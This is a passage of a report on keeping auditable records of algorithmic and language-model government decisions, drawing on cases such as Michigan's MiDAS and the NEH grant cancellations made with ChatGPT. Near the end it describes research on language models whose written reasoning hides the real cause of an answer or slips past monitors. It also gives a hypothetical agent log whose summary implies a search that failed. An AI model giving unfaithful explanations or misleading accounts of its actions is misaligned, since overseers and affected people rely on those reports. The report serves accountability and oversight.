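- Is 3 March the date of the score, the decision or the suspension?
- Who decided, with what authority, and did they look at anything besides the score?
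- What did the agency believe about the household, and how sure was it?
- When does the suspension end?
- What could Novak send to change the result, and where?

If the letter had been based on the short version, Novak might have sent payslips and her rental contract without thinking to mention her brother. The agency might eventually have restored her benefit, but it would have had no reason to look at the electricity file. It could then have suspended her neighbour's benefit the following month on the same grounds.

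### What software can check

An agency with thousands of records will want software to check them. Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse. Software can test a record's *conformance*, which means that it has the required structure, its fields are filled in, and its parts agree. A record has *adequacy* if its answers are specific enough to use. "Contact the responsible office" fills the field for challenges but would not help Novak, and only a reader would notice. A record has *fidelity* if it is true, meaning that the officer considered the listed material and decided for the stated reasons. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right.

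Brandes considers a record sufficient if it is adequate and true, even if the decision was wrong. Novak's record would meet this standard because it describes a poor decision accurately enough for someone to find the mistake.

To see how many defects software can detect, Brandes wrote three fictional records, about a label in a dataset, permission to publish an image, and a change to a clinical trial's registration. Brandes then made 164 copies, each with one deliberate defect, and ran *schema validation*, a common check that compares a record with a template of required fields and permitted values.

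| Defect | Copies | Caught by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| A required section deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer emptied | 60 | 0 |
| A field needed for that type of decision deleted | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record put in conflict | 30 | 0 |

Three further checks caught the other 113. However, Brandes designed the template, the checks and the defects, so these figures do not show how many defects the checks would find in an agency's real records.

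The individual examples are more persuasive, because one case is enough to show that a check can fail. Schema validation accepted a record with all 19 fields that answer the ten questions left blank. The five sample records supplied with Brandes's own format passed all four checks, even though they gave the same instructions for challenging a dataset label as for challenging the admission of software.

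Brandes also falsified one of the records, changing a reviewer's dissenting vote and a model's contrary prediction to agreement. The false record passed every check. Better checks would not catch this, because a program that reads only the record has nothing to compare it with. Someone would have to compare the record with a source that the decision-maker did not write, such as the log of the original votes.

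In another test, a record accurately described a wrong decision. A rule covered only changes made after a trial began enrolling patients, but the system applied it to an earlier change. The software found no fault in that record either, but a person could find the error by comparing two dates in it.

The only real records Brandes examined came from online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and to send a version to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026. The database's format can answer four of the ten questions fully and two partly. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, or how to challenge it. (The statement sent to the user has to explain how to challenge the restriction.)

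Brandes sampled 25 statements, one per platform. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for that. Under a stricter reading of the coding rule, 24 lacked this explanation. One platform had written "VIDE", French for "empty", in a required field. Another said that it did not know the date of the content and had copied the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement.

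The sample is small and comes from private companies, and 23 of the statements date from a single day. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent human coder graded them. Nobody has tested whether claimants or judges do better with a record that answers the ten questions. The narrower conclusion, that a completed field may contain no answer, needs much less evidence, and the US Department of Justice's 32 near-identical justifications for its AI inventory also support it. Software can help find such fields by searching for text that repeats across many records. An agency should also regularly ask someone unfamiliar with the cases to read a few records and explain each decision.

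### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, which is different from a requirement to keep decision records. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs are meant to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after release, and help the organisation that uses it monitor its operation, but not to explain a decision to the person affected.

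The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition cameras. It does not specify which data other systems must record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes. An agency's screening model could therefore comply by logging that it ran at 02:14 and produced 0.83, as long as the logs served those three purposes.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisations that use the systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives six months as the minimum retention period. According to the text published by activeMind.legal, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the vendor may control the only log, so the agency needs a contract that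 gives it access.

A benefit dispute can outlast the six-month minimum for keeping logs. If the agency kept the log of Novak's score for only that long, it could delete the log in early September, and the log would be unavailable at a hearing in October. When the agency makes a decision, it should copy the log entries that the decision relies on into the decision record.

Technical standards may set more detailed requirements. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has officially published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. By then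 they had published only the standard on quality management.

The logging standard is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went to national standards bodies for comment in May. It builds on the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). The European draft has sections on events that signal hazards, substantial modifications and the monitoring of a system in use. For biometric identification, it also covers the people who review a match. Understandably, it has no section on an official's reasons for a decision about an individual, since it is written mainly for companies that supply AI systems.

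The logging duties for benefit systems do not apply until December 2027, but agencies are already buying software they will still be using then. They should write the fields they need into the contract instead of waiting for the standard, which will probably cover only part of a decision record even when it is finished.

### Time and sensitive data

If each full record took 20 minutes to write, HMRC would have needed about 7,900 hours for its 23,794 suspensions, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. Software can do much of this work. In Novak's record, it could fill in the times, sources, score, model version, threshold and saved inputs. The officer would still have to write down the conflict in the evidence, her reasons, the alternatives she considered and what the decision does not establish.

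The agency can also record less for decisions that take nothing away from a household. Solozobov's format has three levels, from a light record with only the required fields to a full one. The agency could keep light records for most households that the model scored but did not flag, and fuller records for a sample of those households and for every adverse decision. An agency that does not have 20 minutes to explain why it is stopping a family's benefit probably does not have time to check the case either, and should suspend fewer families' benefits.

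Detailed records also put more sensitive information in one place. Novak's record contains the name and former address of her brother, who never applied for anything. Data protection law generally requires organisations to collect only what they need, use it for a stated purpose and delete it when that purpose ends. Chappidi and colleagues warn that organisations may be tempted to record everything first and decide later what they need.

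The agency can limit this by saving the line of the electricity file that it relied on and leaving out the household's power consumption. But it can also delete too much. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force that deleted the images of people its face recognition system did not match. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. The record should therefore keep the model's input values at least until the deadline for a challenge has passed, with access limited to those who need them.

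### How records change the people who write them

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who had built, managed or used algorithmic systems at work. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. One respondent described employees becoming "more careful when it came to recording their order and customer details". An official who has to write "nobody has asked her about the difference" may well call and ask her instead, which would be more useful than the record.

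But 23 respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Chappidi and colleagues list things staff may do, including adjusting the timing of entries, describing events favourably and falsifying records. In the most specific account they quote, people made "mass changes" to information so that it met their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. Other respondents described colleagues who worked less or became depressed.

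The respondents came from an online recruitment service and worked in many industries, so the survey cannot show how often benefits officers falsify records. But it suggests a reason they might, since 47 percent said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. If Officer 27 expects her manager to use the entry about the phone call against her, she has a reason to leave it out. If she does, the agency will not learn that its officers are short of time.

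Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies restricting the use of such records to monitor employees. A complete ban would go too far in government, where an official who invents evidence should face consequences. An agency could instead promise not to discipline staff for honestly recording that they had doubts or lacked time for a check. It could also stop using the number of completed records as a performance target.

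It can use information that the officer did not enter to test fidelity. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that the audit trail show who has viewed confidential documents and when, mainly to protect privacy, and that users be unable to alter the trail. These entries would also show whether Officer 27 had opened Novak's application before she wrote that it listed one adult, but not whether she had read it carefully.

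## Recording what the official did with the output

Agencies often answer criticism of a model by saying that a person makes the decision, and a log of the files an official opened helps check that claim. *Human review* is an official's examination of an inference before it takes effect, whether the official reads the whole file or only clicks "accept". In Europe, clicking "accept" may not be enough to make the decision a human one, because under the *SCHUFA* ruling a score that officials draw strongly on can itself count as an automated decision.

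Public descriptions seldom show which kind of review took place. In the 2024 US inventory, agencies said for more than 60% of entries that the AI could not act without direct human involvement. But Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how officials weigh an output against other evidence. Homeland Security, for example, wrote that staff could use one tool's results only for "investigative leads", but did not describe how analysts assess a match.

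### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

For almost two years, Michigan had no official whose work anyone could have recorded. MiDAS cost $47 million and replaced a thirty-year-old computer system in October 2013. The unemployment agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly everyone who investigated fraud. Gilman describes how the system then turned a mismatch in the data into a finding of fraud:

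1. MiDAS searched the previous six years for discrepancies. It created some of them itself, because the agency had not transferred its old data accurately and the system left out recent paper documents. It also averaged a person's quarterly earnings over every week, with the same effect as Robodebt's averaging of annual income.
2. It posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these people had stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write or phone to tell them.
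3. If the claimant did not reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud.
4. Benefits stopped immediately and penalties began. The agency's automatic letters demanded repayment without giving the facts behind the finding, and often went to the wrong address.
5. The claimant had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding only after that. The agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered.

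The third step did the most damage. Silence from someone who had never seen the questions became proof of an intention to deceive.

Many people faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000, and the state took the money from their wages and tax refunds. The state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. Gilman gives two figures from different news accounts for the resulting bankruptcies, more than 1,000 and over 11,000.

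The agency had plenty of warning by 2014, when administrative law judges were regularly hearing appeals against these findings. One judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Managers at the agency complained about such judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who put pressure on the judges. Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015, after a federal class action, pressure from the federal government and heavy press coverage.

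The well-known 93% error rate comes from a review of about 22,000 findings. Gilman attributes the review to the agency, but also quotes a federal appeals court that credited it to the state's Auditor General. A wider review is more informative about human involvement. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that 85% of the 40,195 findings MiDAS made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much they helped. Still, with an error rate of 44%, staff involvement was not a reliable safeguard against false accusations.

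In 2017, Michigan passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud findings. It refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The lawsuits took longer:

| Case | Defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Zynda* | State officials | In 2017, the state agreed to have a person review every fraud allegation |
| *Bauserman* | The agency | $20 million settlement in 2024 for people wrongly accused |
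| *Cahoo* | State officials and three contractors | Two contractors settled for $180,000 in total in 2024, after the officials had been dismissed from the case |
| *Saunders* | The agency | $55 million settlement for people who had to repay before their appeals ended, still awaiting final approval in April 2025 |

Claimants have since alleged in court that the state broke the *Zynda* agreement. A promise that a person will review each case is hard to enforce unless the agency records what that person did.

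### Evidence that someone reviewed the case

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, guidance on overseeing AI in public benefits, hold that a reviewer needs actual power to intervene, together with the time and support to analyse an output and overturn it. An agency can record most of this without much extra work. In Irena Novak's case, the invented agency's software might have logged the following on 4 March:

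| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:48 | Officer 27 opens the case and sees the score of 0.83 and the note "second adult at address" |
| 14:50 | She opens the electricity file |
| 14:53 | She opens Ms Novak's application |
| 15:05 | She issues the suspension |
| 15:20 | She saves her reasons |

The order matters because Officer 27 saw the score, and the main fact behind it, before she read anything else. She may have gone to the electricity file to confirm what she had already seen on the screen. She saved her reasons 15 minutes after issuing the suspension, so a court could fairly ask whether she had worked them out beforehand. Software can prevent that doubt by requiring officials to enter their reasons before they can issue a suspension.

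A reviewer can also use the log to check which evidence the model had not already used. The model had used the electricity file, so rereading it could reveal a copying error but not whether Pavel Novak still lived at the address. The application was a separate source, and it contradicted the file.

The time an official has a file open is weak evidence of how carefully she reviewed it. She might have left it open while she made coffee, and an experienced official may spot a mistake in seconds. Times are more useful across many files. If an official typically spends 20 seconds on files that take five minutes to read, she is not reading them, whatever reasons she records.

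Finally, the record should state what choices the official had, whether any of them required a supervisor's approval, and how many cases the official had to finish that day. Officer 27 had the power to suspend an award, but that does not show she could ignore a flag, ask for more time or refer the case to someone else. Australia's compliance software had no step at which an official could decide against cancelling a benefit.

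### The Home Office's recommendations

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules written by its staff to immigration records. IPIC recommends the next action for an official to consider and lists cases in order of priority. The official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting information about the tool and obtained further documents from lawyers and another charity. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the group reports that officials had to justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and had more time to revise a rejection than an acceptance. These rules encourage officials to agree with the tool. Because officials didn't have to justify acceptances, someone harmed by an accepted recommendation may also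 find no explanation of why the official thought it was right.

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, that it had no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject inappropriate ones (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It said that accepting a recommendation had no effect by itself, because an official still had to enter the action in a separate casework system. It also said that it checked a random sample from its rules every year.

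The ICO accepted this explanation when it decided that the Home Office could keep parts of its guidance secret, but it was not deciding whether the human review was adequate. The separate entry is a safeguard only if the official looks at the case again before making it, rather than copying the recommendation across. The lack of targets is reassuring, but an official with a long queue may still prefer the option that takes less writing.

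Privacy International says that IPIC's recommendations inform decisions on detention, removal and access to services, while the Home Office says that they only help officials choose which case to work on next. Even on the Home Office's account, that choice can determine who faces enforcement first, so officials should record their reason for it.

Privacy International's complaint covers a second tool, used in quarterly reviews of whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The official can accept or reject the tool's recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag or replace it with a device not attached to the body. But an automated "harm score" sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag. A record that an official reviewed the case would therefore be accurate about the recommendation but would wrongly imply that the official also set the minimum time.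 Home Office figures in Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* show that officials used this tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023.

Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025, asking the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating, but the regulator does not appear to have published a decision. IPIC still seems to be in use. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group published in October, lists it among the AI systems that the Home Office is trialling or using.

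### Why an override rate proves little alone

An agency may publish an *override rate*, the percentage of outputs from which its officials depart, as evidence that they use their own judgement. The best-known low rate is probably Poland's. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The reasons critics gave included a lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government needed a proper basis in statute for the data it collected.

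The figure strongly suggests, but does not prove, that staff treated the profile as final. If almost all the profiles were suitable, staff had little to change. Staff also entered people's answers into the computer, so they could have influenced a profile by how they recorded an answer, without overriding the result.

Interpreting a low override rate requires knowing how often the model is wrong. Of the invented agency's original 5,000 flags, 4,000 were on households that had been paid correctly. At the Polish rate, officials would override 29 flags. Even if all 29 overrides were right, 3,971 correctly paid households would lose their benefit. If a much better model made only 29 mistakes in 5,000 flags, the same override rate could mean that officials had caught every error.

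A high rate can be just as misleading. Suppose two teams each review those 5,000 flags and override 80% of them. One team investigates properly, while the other picks cases at random:

| | Careful team | Random team |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overridden | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Overpaid households correctly identified | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correctly paid households that lose their benefit | 0 | 800 |

The random team has the same override rate, but its overrides don't distinguish correct flags from incorrect ones, and it lets 800 overpaid households go. A high override rate can also come from prejudice, if officials excuse people they like and follow the model for everyone else. An agency therefore needs separate override rates for correct and incorrect outputs, and has to check whether they differ between groups of people. To calculate these rates, it must find out what was true in a sample of cases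 that includes both outputs officials accepted and outputs they rejected. Appeals alone are not enough, because people seldom appeal when an official overrides a flag in their favour.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a technical fault that showed incorrect risk scores to staff at an American child-protection agency. The researchers worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about the families, which probably helped them notice the errors.

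### How readily people defer

*Automation bias* means relying too much on a computer's advice despite warning signs from other sources. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for it. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, then compared how often each group followed it.

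None of the three experiments, with 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants respectively, found greater deference to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second experiment, people were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. In that scandal, Gilman recounts, the Dutch tax authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, disproportionately those with low incomes or from ethnic minorities.

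These are good reasons to doubt that officials automatically trust a computer. But the experiments measured whether people deferred more to an algorithm than to an expert, so participants could have trusted both too much. The participants also had no queue of cases and no supervisor waiting for the results.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found much more deference. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to assess, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Reading an X-ray is very different from assessing a benefit claim, but these were trained professionals with the evidence in front of them. Their results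 make HMRC's decision to give its suspensions to temporary staff look even worse.

Since the results vary so much, neither an agency nor its critics can cite research to show whether its officials review cases properly, so the agency has to test the officials itself.

### Designing the review

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research does not yet show which form of oversight works best for benefit decisions. An agency has to choose one and check the results, and its choice also affects how much the record can prove.

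The record could include a provisional judgment that the official writes down before she sees the score. If Officer 27 had first written "ask Ms Novak about the second adult", then seen the score of 0.83 and changed this to "suspend" without opening anything new, a reader would know that the score had changed the decision. If the official sees the score first, nobody else can separate her judgment from the model's, and she may not be able to either.

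However, people can become attached to their first answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The study was small and in another field, but it suggests that answering first reduces deference without necessarily improving decisions. Officials can also make good use of a score they see while they are deciding, as in the child-protection trial in which hospital admissions fell.

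Hiding the score is not enough if the official receives only flagged cases, because she knows that each score was above the threshold. The agency would also have to include some households that the model did not flag, which takes staff time and subjects more families to a check. It would be reasonable to take both steps for a random sample of cases and for decisions that could cause someone to lose their home or liberty, and to show the score from the start in all other cases.

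The agency also has to decide when officials must give reasons. If it asks for them only when an official rejects a recommendation, the people who maintain the model can use the reasons to find where it fails, and it is harder for an official to reject a recommendation as a favour to a friend. But if each explanation takes five minutes, an official who rejects 12 recommendations a day spends an hour more on writing than a colleague who accepts them all, which gives officials an incentive to accept. Requiring equally detailed reasons and equal time for both choices removes that incentive.

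Requiring reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing with the model may only produce more copied sentences, like those in the US inventory. A more specific question would help, such as "Which fact, other than the score, decided this case?" If the agency can't require explanations in every case, it should require them whenever an official takes something from a person, whether or not the official agreed with the model. Under the Home Office's arrangement, an official would have to give a reason for continuing a benefit the model recommended suspending, but not for suspending it.

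Lastly, the agency can add test cases with known answers to the officials' ordinary work. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A benefit agency could invent a household, flag it because of an outdated address, and include a document that reveals the mistake. An official who notices only half of such errors has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of catching five in a row, so a short series of tests can expose a serious problem.

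Some of the test flags must be correct, or an official who rejects every flag will get a perfect score. The invented households must look ordinary enough that officials don't recognise them as tests. Closed cases are more realistic, but the ones that went to appeal tend to be those in which the claimant had the energy and evidence to fight. The agency should keep the test results with the version of the screen and instructions officials were using, since a new layout or a heavier caseload could change how they perform.

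## Recording decisions that rest on a language model

An official can review a model's output properly only if she knows that it came from a model. In April 2025, the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in letters bearing the name of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had supplied many of the reasons for choosing those grants. ChatGPT runs on a *language model*, which learns from large amounts of text and replies to what a user types (the *prompt*).

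### How two officials chose the grants

Judge Colleen McMahon describes the process in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, of 7 May 2026. The President had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had rated every grant since January 2021 by how far it promoted DEI or related causes. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who came from a cost-cutting body called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and had no experience of awarding grants, wanted to cancel more grants than the staff had identified.

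According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), Fox took the 1,162 grants that staff had marked "N/A" and gave ChatGPT a description of each. He began his prompt with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

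Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh read only the short descriptions in a spreadsheet, never the applications. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the termination list's "DEI Rationale" column. The list marked 1,057 grants as DEI, including those that NEH staff had flagged.

Some of the answers made no sense. One grant supported *How the City Became Plastic*, a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added the tag "#DEI". Another grant would have restored the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York. ChatGPT connected this with DEI because the project celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture.

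On 1 April, McDonald asked Fox to spare any project whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then typed McDonald's signature on the letters and sent them. One version cited the President's agenda and an executive order about reducing bureaucracy, without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT. A grantee who read it could not have known that there was a one-line ChatGPT answer to dispute.

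McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds:

- The government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the views it saw in them, and because the Biden administration had awarded them.
- It had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by selecting grants according to race, religion, sex and similar characteristics.
- DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants.

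The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She did not decide whether the cancellations also broke the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which US courts normally review an agency's reasons. So the ruling leaves open how much explanation the act requires from an agency that uses a language model.

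McMahon ordered the government to rescind the cancellations. It appealed on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### What the surviving files showed

The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. None mentioned ChatGPT or the criteria for choosing grants. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to complete the record, and it produced about 3,700 more. The new documents and the sworn testimony of the people involved let her reconstruct most of what had happened:

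| Material | What it showed |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Fox asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI, and nothing about its quality |
| ChatGPT's answers | A project on Chinese American veterans got a "Yes", and one on veterans in West Texas got a "No" |
| The termination lists | DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's explanations unchanged |
| Emails | McDonald regarded the decision as DOGE's |
| Testimony | Nobody at DOGE had read the applications, and Fox agreed with ChatGPT's reasons for several grants |

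The comparison between the two veterans' projects was possible only because the spreadsheet included the "No" answers. An agency that keeps only the outputs it acts on discards the best evidence of how its model treats similar cases.

Other facts could not be recovered because nobody had recorded them, including what ChatGPT should count as DEI and why a person had accepted any particular answer. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant whose funding he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. If he had overridden ChatGPT in this way, a record of it would have been the government's best evidence.

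The answer about plastics is about 180 characters long and begins "This description", although the prompt set a limit of 120 and ruled out that phrase. ChatGPT may have failed to follow the instructions, or Fox may have used different wording for that grant. A reviewer could tell which happened from a log that stored each answer with the exact prompt that produced it.

### What to add to the decision record

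A language model needs more fields than a scoring model because small changes in what it receives can change its answer. On top of the usual contents of a decision record, an agency should keep:

| Field | Contents | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | The user's words, earlier messages the model could see, and *system instructions*, which the agency or vendor adds out of the user's sight | Whether the question was fair |
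| Retrieved documents | Each passage the software looked up and gave to the model, with its source and date | Whether the model had the right rule and the right file |
| Model version and settings | The exact version, and settings such as the amount of randomness | Which model answered, and how to run it again |
| Raw output | The complete reply before anyone changed it, and the replies to any other attempts | Whether the official chose the answer she wanted |
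| Edits | Each change, with its author and time | Which words came from the model |
| Tool calls | Each action the model took through other software, and the result | What the model did, and what it failed to find |

System instructions matter because the official may never see them. If one agency's vendor has told the model to "prioritise the detection of fraud" and another's has not, the two agencies could type the same question about the same family and get different answers.

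Retrieved documents can cause an error that can't be seen in the prompt or the reply. If the invented agency's software retrieves guidance from before the income limit rose to €2,300, the model may correctly apply the old €2,200 limit to a family earning €2,250. An official who reads only the reply will find nothing wrong with the reasoning.

The record should include repeated attempts at the same question, because an official can keep asking until she gets the answer she wants. If a model would answer "Yes" to a question 20% of the time, an official who asks it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one "Yes" (1 − 0.8⁵). If she saves only that answer, a later reader will take it for the model's usual answer.

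An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using *tool calls* to search databases, write files or send messages. Suppose the invented agency asks an agent to check whether a second adult still lives at a claimant's address. Its log might show this:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the claimant's application | One adult at the address |
| 2 | Search the electricity file | A second adult, in an entry 14 months old |
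| 3 | Search the tenancy register for the second adult | Error: register unavailable |
| 4 | Write a summary for the officer | "I found no evidence that the second adult has moved out" |

The summary is true, but an officer would probably read it to mean that the agent had searched the register and found nothing. HMRC made much the same mistake when it treated a missing return flight as evidence that a family had stayed abroad. The log therefore has to include both successful and failed calls. For a call that changes something, such as stopping a payment, it should also show whose authority the agent used and whether an official approved the step beforehand.

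The agency can save space by storing each retrieved document once and referring to it by its hash. As with other decision records, it needs to record the full set of fields only for adverse decisions and a sample of other decisions.

### Why a second run may give a different answer

Replay works well for a simple scoring model, which returns the same score whenever it receives the same inputs. But a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. It builds a reply from *tokens* (words or parts of words) by scoring every possible next token, and the software usually picks at random among the likelier ones. Setting the *temperature* to zero removes that randomness by making the software always take the highest-scoring token.

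Even at temperature zero, a language model can give different replies to the same prompt, because computers round numbers. An ordinary program that calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), it gets 0.1. A language model performs billions of additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may change too.

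Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that other requests no longer affected their order, all 1,000 replies were identical. This change increased the time needed in one test from 26 seconds to 42.

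Changing how a language model is run can change its answers enough to matter. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) changed only the number and type of processors and how many questions a model handled at once. The accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9%. An agency that moves its software to a new data centre could therefore change some of its decisions without changing the model.

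On a yes-or-no question, most cases will get the same answer every time, and the unstable ones are near the borderline. If a model answers "Yes" to a case 60% of the time, a single replay has a 48% chance of contradicting the first answer (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If it answers "Yes" 98% of the time, the chance is about 4%. One matching replay is therefore weak evidence that an answer is stable. It would be better to run an important case 20 times and record the split. An official who sees "Yes" in only 12 of 20 runs can tell that the case is doubtful, which she couldn't tell from a single "Yes".

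Often the agency cannot run the old model. ChatGPT is a service, and OpenAI regularly replaces the models it runs on. In March 2025 the standard model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026, three months before McMahon's ruling. Anyone who typed Fox's prompt into ChatGPT now would be testing a different model.

An agency can avoid this by running a model whose files it holds, or by getting a contract that keeps a fixed version available until the deadline for appeals has passed. If it can do neither, the saved output is the only evidence of what the model produced. Replay can still show how the current model treats similar cases.

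### Why the model's explanation may not be the cause

Fox asked the model for an explanation with each answer, and many agencies will want to do the same. The model generates this explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe the calculation behind the answer, even though it looks like a statement of reasons.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. A benefits file contains many such hints. If a caseworker has written "I don't believe her" in the margin, the model may follow that opinion and then give an explanation that cites only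 payslips.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's explanation of a calculation with how the model did it. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

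The problem is much smaller in some models and tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether it is north of it. Sometimes a model answered "Yes" to both and gave plausible reasons each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues found that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. Most benefit cases are probably not that hard for a language model, so this finding gives agencies only limited reassurance.

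Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages do not apply to the models agencies use today, but the method still does. To test an explanation, staff can change one fact in the case and run it again several times. For the grant on Chinese American veterans, they could delete "Chinese American" from the description and leave the rest unchanged. If the answer usually changed from "Yes" to "No", the ethnic group was decisive, whatever explanation the model had given. The record should label the model's explanation as model output and include the results of any such test beside it.

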